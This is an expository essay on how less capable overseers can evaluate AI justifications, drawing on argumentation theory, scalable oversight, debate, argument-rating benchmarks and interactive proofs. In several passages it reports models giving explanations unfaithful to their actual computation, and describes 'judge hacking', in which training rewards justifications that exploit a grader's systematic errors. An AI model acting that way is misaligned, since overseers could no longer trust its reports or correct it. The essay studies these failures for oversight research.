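# How a less competent overseer can evaluate an AI's justifications

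## The problem of judging reasons one could not have produced

People often have to judge claims they lack the knowledge to make themselves, as when a patient hears a diagnosis or a manager signs off on software she could not have written. Philosophers have discussed this problem since antiquity. In Plato's *Charmides* (170d–e, trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks whether someone without medical knowledge can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

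Socrates argues that only a doctor can test a doctor. He imagines a man whose only expertise is a general "science of science", a knowledge of what knowledge is. This man might recognize that a doctor knows something. But to find out whether the doctor knows medicine, he would have to judge whether the doctor's statements about health and disease are true and his treatments right, which takes medical knowledge. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) treats this argument as an early statement of the layperson's problem of deciding which experts to trust. The argument is incomplete, because a patient who cannot assess a treatment can still notice that the fever went down, or that the doctor gave two incompatible answers to the same question. How far such partial checks can go is still in dispute.

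The same problem now arises with language models, AI systems that produce text. A model answers a question and gives reasons for its answer, called its justification. An overseer, either a person or a weaker AI model, must then accept, reject or grade the answer, although the overseer could not have produced those reasons and may be unable to follow them all. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) give multistep derivations and audits of long schedules as examples. They point out that reading such an argument is not enough for the user to decide whether to accept the claim, and they ask whether the user can get grounds for a decision by challenging the model in limited time and with limited effort.

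### Four properties of a justification

A justification can be persuasive, cogent, sound or faithful. These are easy to run together, and each can occur without the other three.

The persuasiveness of a justification is how likely people are to accept it. Suppose a user with a cold hints that he would like antibiotics, and a model replies, warmly and confidently, that antibiotics cure colds because thousands of people have felt better within ten days of taking them. Many readers would accept this, but the evidence gives the conclusion almost no support, since most colds clear up in that time anyway. The conclusion is also false. If the model gave this answer because of the user's hint, its stated reasons are also not the actual reasons for its answer.

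An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient for it. *Cogency* (Vorobej, 2009) describes a cogent argument as one that it is rational for a given person, in a given context, to be persuaded by. Suppose a pharmacist asks a model whether two drugs are safe together. The model answers that they are, because the hospital's reference table lists the pair as safe and the table is correct. The table has always been reliable, but this entry has an unnoticed misprint. The pharmacist has good reason to accept both premises, so the argument is cogent for her even though the premise that the table is correct is false. The argument may still fail to persuade her if she distrusts anything a chatbot writes. It may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, since the model may have guessed first and found the table afterwards.

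Soundness is stricter about truth and indifferent to the audience. In the definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* takes from classical logic, an argument is valid if its premises cannot be true while its conclusion is false, and a valid argument with true premises is sound. Imagine that a model correctly proves a statement about prime numbers from a theorem that the reader has never met, cannot check and has no reason to believe. The proof is sound. For this reader it is not cogent, and she may well shrug it off. If the model had simply remembered the result and composed the proof later, the proof is unfaithful too. Circular arguments show the gap between soundness and cogency even more plainly: "2027 is prime, therefore 2027 is prime" is a sound argument, and it is useless to anyone who doubted the conclusion. (In the theory of proof systems the word has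 another meaning, which Zhang and colleagues use: there a checking procedure is sound if it has only a small chance of accepting a false claim.)

Faithfulness is how accurately a stated justification reflects the process that produced the answer. A model might choose option B on a multiple-choice test and explain that it did so because B was the right answer to the previous six questions. If that is why it chose B, the explanation is faithful, but it gives no good reason to believe B is correct and would convince hardly anyone.

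An overseer deciding whether to accept an answer most wants to know whether the reasons for it are sound. If she cannot tell, she can still ask whether they are cogent for someone in her position. The discussion from here on is therefore mainly about soundness and cogency. Faithfulness matters less for her decision, because sound reasons support an answer however the model arrived at it.

An AI's justification can be sound and still unfaithful to how the AI reached its answer, and researchers have observed this in practice. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by the AI company Anthropic, computed 36 + 59. One computational path estimated the rough size of the total, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it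 described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. That method is correct and does give 95, so it justifies the answer, but the model didn't use it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) offers a likely reason: the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such a guide. The tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so the account of the two paths is surely incomplete, but it still clearly differs from the school method.

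Unfaithfulness does matter when an overseer wants to predict how a model will behave in other cases, or to learn what influenced it in this one. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that models write out before they answer. In one experiment, researchers planted an answer in the prompt, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and the paper cites a warning that such tests can overstate the problem. Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not answer the overseer's main question. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) argues that an explanation can accurately describe a model that predicts well and still be wrong about how the world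 works.

### Absolute and relative grounds

Suppose a model writes a program that is meant to return the number of days in any month of any year, but the program always gives February 28 days. It passes all its tests because they cover only 2025 and 2026, neither of which is a leap year. The model then argues that any program that passes its tests is correct, that this program passes its tests, and that it is therefore correct. The human reviewer already believes the first premise, which is false.

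The conclusion follows from the premises. The reviewer already accepts the first premise and can confirm the second by looking at the test results. He sees no flaw in the argument, but the function will give the wrong answer in February 2028.

If the reviewer accepts the argument because it fits what he already believes, his verdict rests on relative grounds, meaning premises and standards of inference he already accepts. Absolute grounds depend on whether the reasons are true and support the conclusion, whatever the overseer believed beforehand. On absolute grounds, the argument fails at its first premise. Accepting it is a false acceptance, a term that covers accepting a wrong answer or an unsound justification. If the function had handled leap years properly, the reviewer would have reached a true conclusion by the same bad argument. An experimenter who compares verdicts with an answer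 key would count that as a success, so reported judge accuracy can include correct verdicts reached through unsound arguments.

Relative grounds can also lead an overseer to reject good reasons. Suppose a second model points to the line that fixes February at 28 days and notes that 2028 is a leap year. The objection is sound, but a reviewer who held rigidly to his premise that passing tests show the code is correct would have to conclude that the objection is mistaken. In practice, he could run the function for February 2028 and see that it returns 28. Someone who thinks overseers can reach absolute grounds will reply that this result does not depend on what the reviewer believed about tests. A sceptic will answer that he still has to trust the calendar rule and the computer, and accept that one counterexample refutes a general claim. He already holds those beliefs, so he has used some of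 his premises to correct another.

Whether an argument is cogent depends partly on the person it addresses. *Trudy Govier and Premise Adequacy* (Allen, 2013) examines the philosopher Trudy Govier's account, on which a premise is acceptable if the person addressed can reasonably accept it. Allen observes that her other two conditions do not depend on the person, since the premises must in fact be relevant and give good grounds, whether or not anyone is justified in thinking they do. Even acceptability requires more than belief. Govier counts a premise as unacceptable if common knowledge refutes it, and programmers commonly know that tests miss errors, so most reviewers could not reasonably accept the model's first premise. A trainee whose only teacher had taught him that premise might reasonably accept it, and the argument would then be cogent for him but still unsound.

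Govier describes the traditional notion of soundness as "absolute and timeless", and doubts that it can guide people who must judge arguments with the knowledge they have. Allen thinks a theory can keep both this absolute standard and one relative to the person judging. He suggests that a good argument must have true premises, and that an argument is good relative to a person if that person is justified in believing it meets the conditions for a good argument. On this proposal, an overseer who judges from her own evidence is still aiming at an absolute standard, although she can miss it through no fault of her own.

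### Why the verdict matters in training

When a company uses a finished model, a reviewer who wrongly accepts its code lets one faulty function into one program. During training, the same mistake spreads to other outputs because the overseer's verdict is used as the reward. Developers train language models partly by collecting grades for their outputs, from people or other models, and adjusting the model to make the kinds of outputs that earned high grades more likely.

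If the reviewer in the example supplies the grades, training will favor functions that pass the tests over functions that work, wherever the two differ. It will also favor justifications that start from his mistaken rule. Random slips in his grading would partly cancel out over thousands of examples, but a systematic error pushes the model the same way every time. Training can therefore produce judge hacking, in which a model wins a judge's approval by exploiting the judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. The model doesn't have to intend to deceive him, because training reinforces whatever justifications he grades highly. Its justifications then become more persuasive but no sounder, and sometimes less sound.

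### Scalable oversight and its experiments

Research on scalable oversight tries to prevent this with methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the supervised system is more capable than its supervisor. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) count labels, reward signals and critiques as forms of supervision, and want methods that keep working after models reach broadly human-level performance.

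The overseer may lack time rather than intelligence. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that the central case is one in which humans could understand any single action of an AI if they spent long enough on it, but don't have time to do this for every action. A discussion under the essay uses the example of an AI that fixes a bug, runs its own tests and submits the change for review. The reviewer needs to understand the fix well enough to say how good it is and whether it does harm, but he doesn't need to know the best possible fix. This is a lower standard than the one Socrates set, but a reviewer with ten minutes per change may still be unable to meet it.

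An oversight method is hard to test when nobody is more competent than the model, because nobody can tell whether the overseer judged correctly. Researchers get around this with sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues take from a 2021 proposal by Ajeya Cotra. They choose a task on which a model does better than novices but worse than experts. The novices oversee the model without help from the experts, who grade the result at the end. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training must get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice, and they may not consult clinicians or the medical literature. In Bowman and colleagues' own experiment, the gap between novices and experts on one task came entirely from a time limit. Participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which ordinarily takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Existing answer keys took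 the place of the experts.

Two set-ups recur in the experiments, where the overseer is usually called the judge. In consultancy, one model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Michael and colleagues introduced this set-up in 2023 as a baseline, and experimenters often assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time so that the judge cannot simply agree. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue against each other before a weaker judge; in some versions, one model proposes an answer and the other criticizes it. Debate deliberately gives one side an incentive to make a wrong answer look right. Bowman and colleagues regard this as an advantage for testing, because the judge then faces capable, misleading arguments even when the model is normally helpful.

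Philosophers and AI researchers hold four main views about what a weaker overseer can do. Some think she can check a justification on absolute grounds, because testing a step is often much easier than finding it. Others reply that, however careful she is, she can judge reasons only from premises and standards of inference she already accepts. A third group would have her spend less effort on the argument and instead judge the source by its track record, interests and agreement with other sources. Debate researchers hope that a contest between AIs will make up for her weakness, since a rival model has the ability and incentive to expose errors she would miss.

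## How the quality of an argument is defined and measured

An overseer needs a standard for grading justifications, and researchers need a way to measure how well she grades them. Logicians and argumentation theorists have proposed several standards, which differ in how much they depend on the audience. Under a standard that depends on the audience, two careful overseers with different beliefs can correctly give the same argument different grades.

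### Four standards applied to one argument

Suppose a town council asks a language model what to do about crashes on Mill Road. The model recommends a 20 mph limit because a neighboring town introduced one on its main street and crashes there fell by a third the following year.

The argument is not deductively valid, because crashes could have fallen in the next town even if a 20 mph limit is a bad idea for Mill Road. Adding the premise that whatever worked in the next town is right for Mill Road too would make the argument valid, but it would be sound only if that sweeping premise were true. Neither validity nor soundness depends on who is listening. Both are very demanding standards, since most arguments about what to do support their conclusions without guaranteeing them.

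Cogency allows such reasons. Of Govier's three conditions (acceptability, relevance and adequate grounds), only the first depends on the person addressed. If the next town published its crash figures and nobody has disputed them, the councillors can reasonably accept the premise, and it is clearly relevant. The grounds are weak, though, because the evidence comes from one street in one year. Councils often lower a limit after an unusually bad year, so crashes might have fallen anyway.

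Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, point out that irrelevant premises can never give adequate grounds, while acceptable and relevant ones may still be insufficient. Adequate grounds are therefore the hardest condition to meet, and they are also hard for a less competent overseer to check. A councillor who doesn't know that a normal year usually follows an unusually bad one will think a fall of a third is enough evidence.

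In 2008, Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno catalogued common patterns of reasoning, which they called argumentation schemes, and gave each one a list of critical questions. A listener should provisionally accept an argument that fits a scheme, but may withdraw that acceptance if the arguer has no good answer to one of the questions. The Mill Road argument fits the scheme for analogy, so the council should ask whether crashes fell in the next town, whether the two streets differ in ways that matter, and whether the limit failed in another similar town. If the councillors read it as an argument from consequences instead, they will also ask about bad effects, such as drivers moving to side streets.

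Each type of argument has a set of critical questions, which are the same for any audience. A weaker overseer therefore doesn't have to think of the objections herself, but she still has to judge the replies. If the model replies that the two streets carry similar traffic, she needs a traffic count or some reason to trust the reply.

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses a taxonomy that Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017. The taxonomy divides argument quality into logical, rhetorical and dialectical dimensions. Logical quality is cogency, with almost the same conditions as Govier's. Rhetorical quality is how well the argument can persuade its intended audience through the arguer's credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, tone and arrangement. Dialectical quality is how much the argument helps people resolve a disagreement,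 which depends on whether the audience accepts it, whether it moves the discussion forward and whether it rebuts counterarguments.

The Mill Road argument is rhetorically strong because it is short and cites a definite number from a familiar place, but it is dialectically weak because it doesn't address the worry a councillor might have about slower buses. Rhetorical quality is defined entirely by the audience and is close to plain persuasiveness. An overseer who gives a single overall grade can easily let rhetorical quality raise her opinion of the logic.

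### Ratings, comparisons and agreement

Researchers collect judgments in two main ways. Raters can grade each argument separately on a fixed scale, say from 1 to 5. This gives an absolute rating, though a rater can still give a 5 out of prejudice. People also use such scales differently, so one rater's 3 is another's 4. To avoid this, researchers often show raters two arguments and ask only which is better.

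The Bradley-Terry model turns these comparisons into scores. It gives each argument *i* a positive strength γᵢ and estimates the strengths from the formula

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

Suppose 12 raters compare arguments A and B, and 9 of them prefer A. Another 12 compare B and C, and 8 prefer B. Strengths of 6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit these results exactly, since 6/(6+2) is 75% and 2/(2+1) is 67%. The model predicts that A would beat C in 6/(6+1), or 86%, of comparisons, although no rater compared the two.

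Strengths of 60, 20 and 10 would fit equally well, because only the ratios matter. The scores show which argument raters prefer, but not whether any of them is good. If A, B and C were all circular, one of them would still come first. An overseer can therefore use the scores to choose between two answers, but not to decide whether to accept or reject a single justification.

To find out how far two raters agree, a researcher can count how often they give the same verdict, but they will sometimes do so by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

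κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means that two reviewers agree perfectly, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance. If two reviewers each accepted 80% of justifications at random, they would both accept 64% and both reject 4%, and so agree 68% of the time. If they actually agree 84% of the time, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

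For grades on a scale, researchers often report a correlation instead, which can hide leniency. If a judge's grades are always 0.4 higher than an expert's, the two sets of grades correlate perfectly, yet the judge would accept many justifications that the expert would reject.

### How closely language models match untrained raters

Ocampo and colleagues asked 12 openly available language models to repeat comparisons that paid online workers had already made. The workers had compared arguments from a collection of 1,271 on 20 debate topics, making 13,952 comparisons on each of Wachsmuth's three dimensions. The models chose the better argument or declared a tie. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

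Llama-70B, given three sample comparisons for each topic, performed best. It chose the same label as the workers 53% of the time, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.493, which it calls moderate. That figure isn't on the usual scale, since the paper reports 0.41 to 0.44 for a baseline that always answers "A", and the standard formula gives exactly 0 to a rater who never varies. The workers chose "A" in about 47% of cases and "B" in about 40%. If Llama-70B used the labels in similar proportions, chance agreement would be about 40%, and the standard kappa would be close to 0.2.

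The Bradley-Terry rankings are better evidence that the model detected real differences in argument quality. Llama-70B's scores correlated at 0.47 with the scores derived from the workers' comparisons, against 0.10 for the baseline that always chose "A" and roughly 0 for random choices. Its results were nearly identical for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality.

Only one worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two workers would have agreed. Matching the workers 53% of the time is close to the best any judge could do if two workers would have agreed only 60% of the time, but poor if they would have agreed 90% of the time. A model's consistency across runs can't replace this figure, because a consistent model can still disagree with the workers. Mistral-7B, one of the smallest models, gave the same labels in all three runs, but with the simplest prompt it matched the workers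 only 27% of the time, less often than random choices did.

### Grading arguments on questions with no agreed answer

Experts might be expected to agree more than untrained workers, at least if they have a precise rubric and plenty of time. The dataset LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) tests this on conceptual questions. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) define these as questions that no accessible ground truth or accepted method settles, but on which people can make progress by considering arguments. One of their examples is whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory.

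Their premise is that arguments about such questions are easier to grade than conclusions, especially when the grader knows what each argument is in reply to. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism and Bob objects that it fails when the amount of well-being is infinite. His objection is sensible if Alice left this possibility open, but nearly irrelevant if she said she was discussing only finite cases. A rater can judge this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

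Cooper and colleagues admit that they have little theoretical support for the premise. They point out instead that although philosophers rarely settle large debates, people on both sides often recognize the same arguments as important, and textbooks focus on them. This is good evidence that philosophers agree on which arguments deserve a reply, but weaker evidence that they agree on which ones succeed. The premise also fails when a critique simply denies a disputed claim on which the whole position depends, such as the existence of God, because the rater can't grade that critique without taking a side on the conclusion.

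The LMCA dataset now contains 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 expert ratings. A position may be a single sentence or a long essay. Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria. One position is a purported derivation of a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", which is mistaken because the premise only reports what she believes. Another critique, which is correct, is that the hidden "ought" is in the second premise, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Emery Cooper, the main rater, scored the two critiques as follows.

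| Criterion | What the rater asks | Mistaken critique | Correct critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much would the position suffer if the claims under attack were false? | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true? | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | Can a careful reader pin down what it means? | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing? | 0 | 0 |
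| Single issue | Does it keep to one objection? | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? | 0 | 1 |

Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave the mistaken critique an overall score of 0.9 and judged both of its claims true. The critique is clear and attacks the right target, so a reader who doesn't check the decisive step could easily make the same error.

The overall score starts from centrality multiplied by strength, which estimates how far the critique should lower a reader's confidence in the position. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would be enough to establish the conclusion. The conclusion then has a 75% chance of being true. Refuting X lowers this to 50%, a drop of one third, so a critique of X has a centrality of about 1/3. If the critique only half succeeds, its strength is 0.5 and the product is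 about 0.17.

This rubric is meant to measure truth, but it still refers to an audience. Raters must imagine a reader who finds the position compelling and hasn't thought of any objections. They should check logical claims where they can and otherwise use their own degree of belief. When a critique appeals to intuition, they combine their own reaction with a guess at the average person's. The rubric gives no strength to appeals to authority. A critique of the view that mind and body are separate scores zero for strength if its only point is that most philosophers reject the view, although a layperson might reasonably give that fact some weight.

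### How far the experts agree, and whether they should

Rating a critique takes at least several minutes and sometimes more than half an hour, according to the announcement *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*. The effort seems to help. On 209 critiques that both Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on a weighted average of the criteria, while the ratings of GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed from hers by 0.208.

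In a separate test, four people rated the same 52 critiques, and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their differences, with instructions to change a rating only for a reason, not just because others disagreed. Cooper and colleagues report that most large disagreements came from different readings of the texts or different ideas of how much detail a refutation needs. Discussion settled nearly all of them, although the raters counted a disagreement as settled once all their ratings were within 0.3 of each other, which is a wide gap on a scale from 0 to 1.

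Three large disagreements remained. One was over a critique of the position that lacking money doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique's point is that if one person is born without legs and another has theirs removed by the government at birth, it is odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three other raters gave it 0.70 to 0.78. All the raters could follow the comparison, but they differed in how compelling they found it.

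Such cases support treating some disagreement as a legitimate difference of perspective. If strength means how much a critique should move a reader, it can vary with what the reader already believes. Another position in the dataset is that selecting an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally like deafening a newborn. The critique is that the selected child would otherwise not exist, so the choice does not make that child worse off. It relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find that view compelling at first, but a reader who knows the standard objections to it should be less impressed. An average of these readers' scores might not reflect how strong the critique is for either group.

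This defence doesn't cover every disagreement. If two people give the Aunt Dahlia critique 0 and 0.9, one of them has misread the premise, so the gap isn't a difference in perspective. The discussions suggest that experts' disagreements come more often from differing interpretations, which they can frequently clear up by talking, than from clashing intuitions. Cooper and colleagues add that other raters might have produced a different result.

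### Model scores and a judge trained on the ratings

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, reports a model's LMCA score as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. The dataset's makers estimate that even an ideal judge would score about 85, because the experts' ratings are noisy.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) combines LMCA with two smaller tests, one of decision theory and one of logical consistency. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the index with 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, and the best models were also well below the ceiling on LMCA alone. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and the researchers loosely expected models to start approaching the LMCA ceiling within about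 a year.

An overseer could use such a model as an adviser, or train a cheaper one to imitate the experts. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt at the second approach with Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small open model. Given a position and a critique, the model had to predict a single digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. Its rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability it gave each one. The researchers trained it to put most of its probability on digits close to the expert's rating. They therefore needed only ratings from the experts, who would have taken far longer to write out examples of good reasoning.

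A Qwen model was trained on five different splits of the data and tested each time on critiques it hadn't seen. The error measured how often a judge put two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, with larger penalties where the expert saw a larger difference between them. Training closed about half the gap between the original Qwen model and Claude Opus 4.8. On one split, longer training reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

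Most of the improvement came from bad critiques that the original model had overrated. In one test set, the original model gave an average score of 0.72 to 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. It scored 29% of them at 0.9 or higher, compared with 10% of equally bad human-written critiques. After training, it scored none of either kind that high. Part of the gap between model-written and human-written critiques may come from how the dataset was built, because its makers included model-written critiques that had divided or misled earlier AI judges. But weak criticism from models is common elsewhere too. In *The Counterexample Game* (2026), one instance of a model attacks a definition of a concept such as "friend" with a counterexample, and another instance repairs the definition. Five human experts judged many of the model-written counterexamples invalid, and so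 did Claude Opus 4.5.

The trained judge may have learned to recognize a style of writing instead of a bad argument. To test this, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the improvement remained. In Mandarin translation, the trained judge did worse than the original model on two of the five splits. Longer training on one of the other splits lowered its error in Mandarin from 0.084 to 0.055, so stopping training too early may partly explain the two poor results. These tests rule out simple memorization of English phrases, but a superficial cue that survives rewording, such as the general type of objection, could still explain part of the gain.

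The researchers hope to use judges like this one to reward models for better reasoning, and expect those models to exploit the judge's weaknesses. For example, if the original model had been the judge, a model could have earned 0.9 for critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless.

### Scoring a model's defence instead of its verdict

LMCA relies on experts to grade each argument. Henselmans and colleagues instead asked whether a model can defend its own argument under questioning, whichever side it takes. They tested nine models on 200 moral dilemmas with no clearly preferred answer, using a four-phase protocol.

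1. The model reads the dilemma and gives its verdict. The researchers keep two texts, the reasoning it wrote before the verdict and the justification it then gave the reader, and put each one through the remaining phases separately.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides which of Walton's schemes each text mainly uses. It takes the critical questions for that scheme and rewords them to fit the people and stakes in the dilemma.
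3. The model under test answers the questions. When it has to defend its earlier reasoning, the researchers insert that text into the conversation, since the model usually cannot see it otherwise.
4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score every answer on Govier's three conditions as not met, partly met or fully met. They then score the defence as a whole, including whether it deals adequately with the questions.

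The models generally defended themselves well, with average scores from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judges found at least one failure in 18% of the scored defences. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 accounted for about two thirds of these, with failure rates of 55% and 51%, while no other model was above 13%. In almost all the failures, the grounds or the defence as a whole were inadequate, and hardly any involved irrelevant or unacceptable premises.

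A low score often meant that the model had become more cautious. Defences with weak grounds contained more words such as "might" and more expressions of doubt, and outright self-contradiction explained only about an eighth of the failures on grounds. A model that concedes a good objection can therefore score lower than one that just repeats itself. Henselmans and colleagues note that the rubric records whether a claim has become narrower, but not whether the narrowing was justified. Using the score as a training reward could teach models to keep defending claims they should narrow or drop.

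The models defended their earlier reasoning slightly better than the justifications they gave readers. This held for all eight models whose reasoning the researchers could score (GPT-5.4's was encrypted), but the average differences on individual criteria were only 0.002 to 0.037. The researchers suspect that a model writing for a reader leaves out trade-offs that would strengthen its grounds. A simpler possible explanation is that a model could see both its reasoning and its justification when defending its reasoning, but only the justification when defending that.

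The reasoning and the justification also used different types of argument in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. A single judge assigned all the labels, so some of these differences may come from inconsistent labelling. If the shift towards consequences is real, someone who reads only the justifications will overestimate how much the models based their decisions on consequences.

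### What agreement between raters shows

High agreement shows that raters apply similar standards. It is evidence that they are right only if a mistake by one of them would probably have made them disagree. For example, two reviewers who believe that passing tests proves a program correct will both accept a faulty calendar function that passes its tests.

Shared error is a particular danger with AI judges, because developers train them on similar text and in similar ways. In Ocampo and colleagues' experiment, the scores of Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which come from different companies, correlated at 0.83. Neither model's scores correlated above 0.48 with those based on the workers' choices. Some of the difference must come from noise in the human data, since only one worker judged each pair. But the models may also share preferences that the workers lack, and these figures can't show whose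 preferences follow the quality of the arguments more closely.

The two judges in Henselmans and colleagues' study agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed. If each judge flagged failures at the overall rate of 18%, they would agree about 70% of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.65. People reviewed the 352 cases in which the judges disagreed and chose the correct score. When the judges agreed, their score stood, so any mistake they both made would have gone uncorrected. The protocol is not designed to measure whether a model's answer to a dilemma is true, and models that choose opposite sides can both get high scores.

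LMCA offers better evidence that graders can judge an argument without favoring their own conclusions. Cooper and colleagues report that raters agreed closely on the strength of one critique even when they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct, so they can't simply have rewarded the side they favored. They could still share assumptions about what makes an argument strong, because they work on similar questions, used the same rubric and discussed their ratings with each other.

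The reference ratings also depend heavily on one person. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and many of them have no second human rating. She also rechecked some of her ratings after seeing where the strongest AI judges disagreed with her most, so the ratings used to score models aren't completely independent of models. A high LMCA score therefore mainly shows that a model judges arguments as Cooper and a few colleagues do. How useful that is to an overseer depends on how good the raters' judgment is, which the overseer may be no better able to assess than the arguments themselves.

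Some checks don't need a reference rater. In the consistency test in Cooper and colleagues' index, one instance of a model estimates how likely claim A is, and another instance of the same model estimates how likely it is that A and B are both true. If the second probability is higher than the first, at least one of the answers is wrong, and an overseer can detect this without understanding the subject. However, consistent answers may still both be wrong.

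## The view that a weaker overseer can check a justification on absolute grounds

Some people think a weaker overseer can check a justification on absolute grounds, meaning that she can often test whether the answer is true as well as catch the model contradicting itself. Their main reason is that checking an answer can take far less skill and effort than finding it.

Suppose she asks a model for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. Finding them by hand means trying one possible divisor after another, but checking the model's answer, 83 and 97, takes a single multiplication. She only has to trust multiplication, so the check works just as well if the model guessed or is trying to deceive her.

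Many claims have no check as short as this. For example, 8,053 is prime, but a model can't show that with one multiplication. The overseer would have to rule out every possible divisor or follow an argument that none exists.

### Interactive proofs

When no short check is available, the overseer can sometimes question the model instead. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff formalized this idea in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited computing power of a claim. The verifier asks questions, usually choosing them partly at random, and then accepts or rejects the claim. The procedure has to meet two conditions.

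- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover has more than a small chance of convincing the verifier, whatever strategy it uses.

By convention, "high" means at least 2/3 and "small" means at most 1/3. Repeating the procedure and combining the verdicts makes both kinds of error as rare as desired.

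Soundness in this sense is a property of a checking procedure, not of the argument being checked, so an overseer can verify an answer without learning whether the argument for it is any good. If a model argues from numerology that the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97, she can multiply them and accept the answer on absolute grounds. Her multiplication doesn't test the numerology, which is still nonsense.

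### Two random checks

Zhang and colleagues illustrate random checking with a conference schedule. Suppose a model draws up a schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organizer lists all 200 requirements that would have to hold for the claim to be true, for example that Lee's keynote doesn't overlap with Lee's panel. She writes the list before she questions the model, so its answers can't influence what she checks. Then she repeatedly picks a requirement at random and compares the relevant schedule entries with her own records.

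If the schedule has one hidden conflict, each check finds it with probability 1/200. The chance that *n* independent checks all miss it is (199/200)ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 598. Checking every requirement on the list once would have taken 200 checks and made her certain. Even if she picked requirements at random without repeating any, she would need 190 checks to reach 95% confidence.

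A test that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 does far better on a different task, checking matrix multiplication. Suppose a model outputs matrix C as the product of matrices A and B. The reviewer tosses a coin for each column of C to make a list *t* of zeros and ones. She multiplies B by *t*, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times *t*. If C is correct, the two always match.

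If A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the model gives the last entry as 51. The reviewer's two coins can land in four ways.

| Coin tosses *t* | A times (B times *t*) | C times *t* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
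| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

The wrong entry is in the second column, so the test catches it whenever the second coin gives a 1. The same reasoning works for matrices of any size. If a column contains an error, at least one of the two results for that column's coin will reveal it, however the other coins land. Each round therefore catches a wrong matrix with probability at least 1/2. The chance of missing the error is at most 1/32, about 3%, after five rounds and less than one in a million after twenty.

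Freivalds' test also takes little computation. Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns takes about two billion additions and multiplications, while five rounds of the test take about 30 million.

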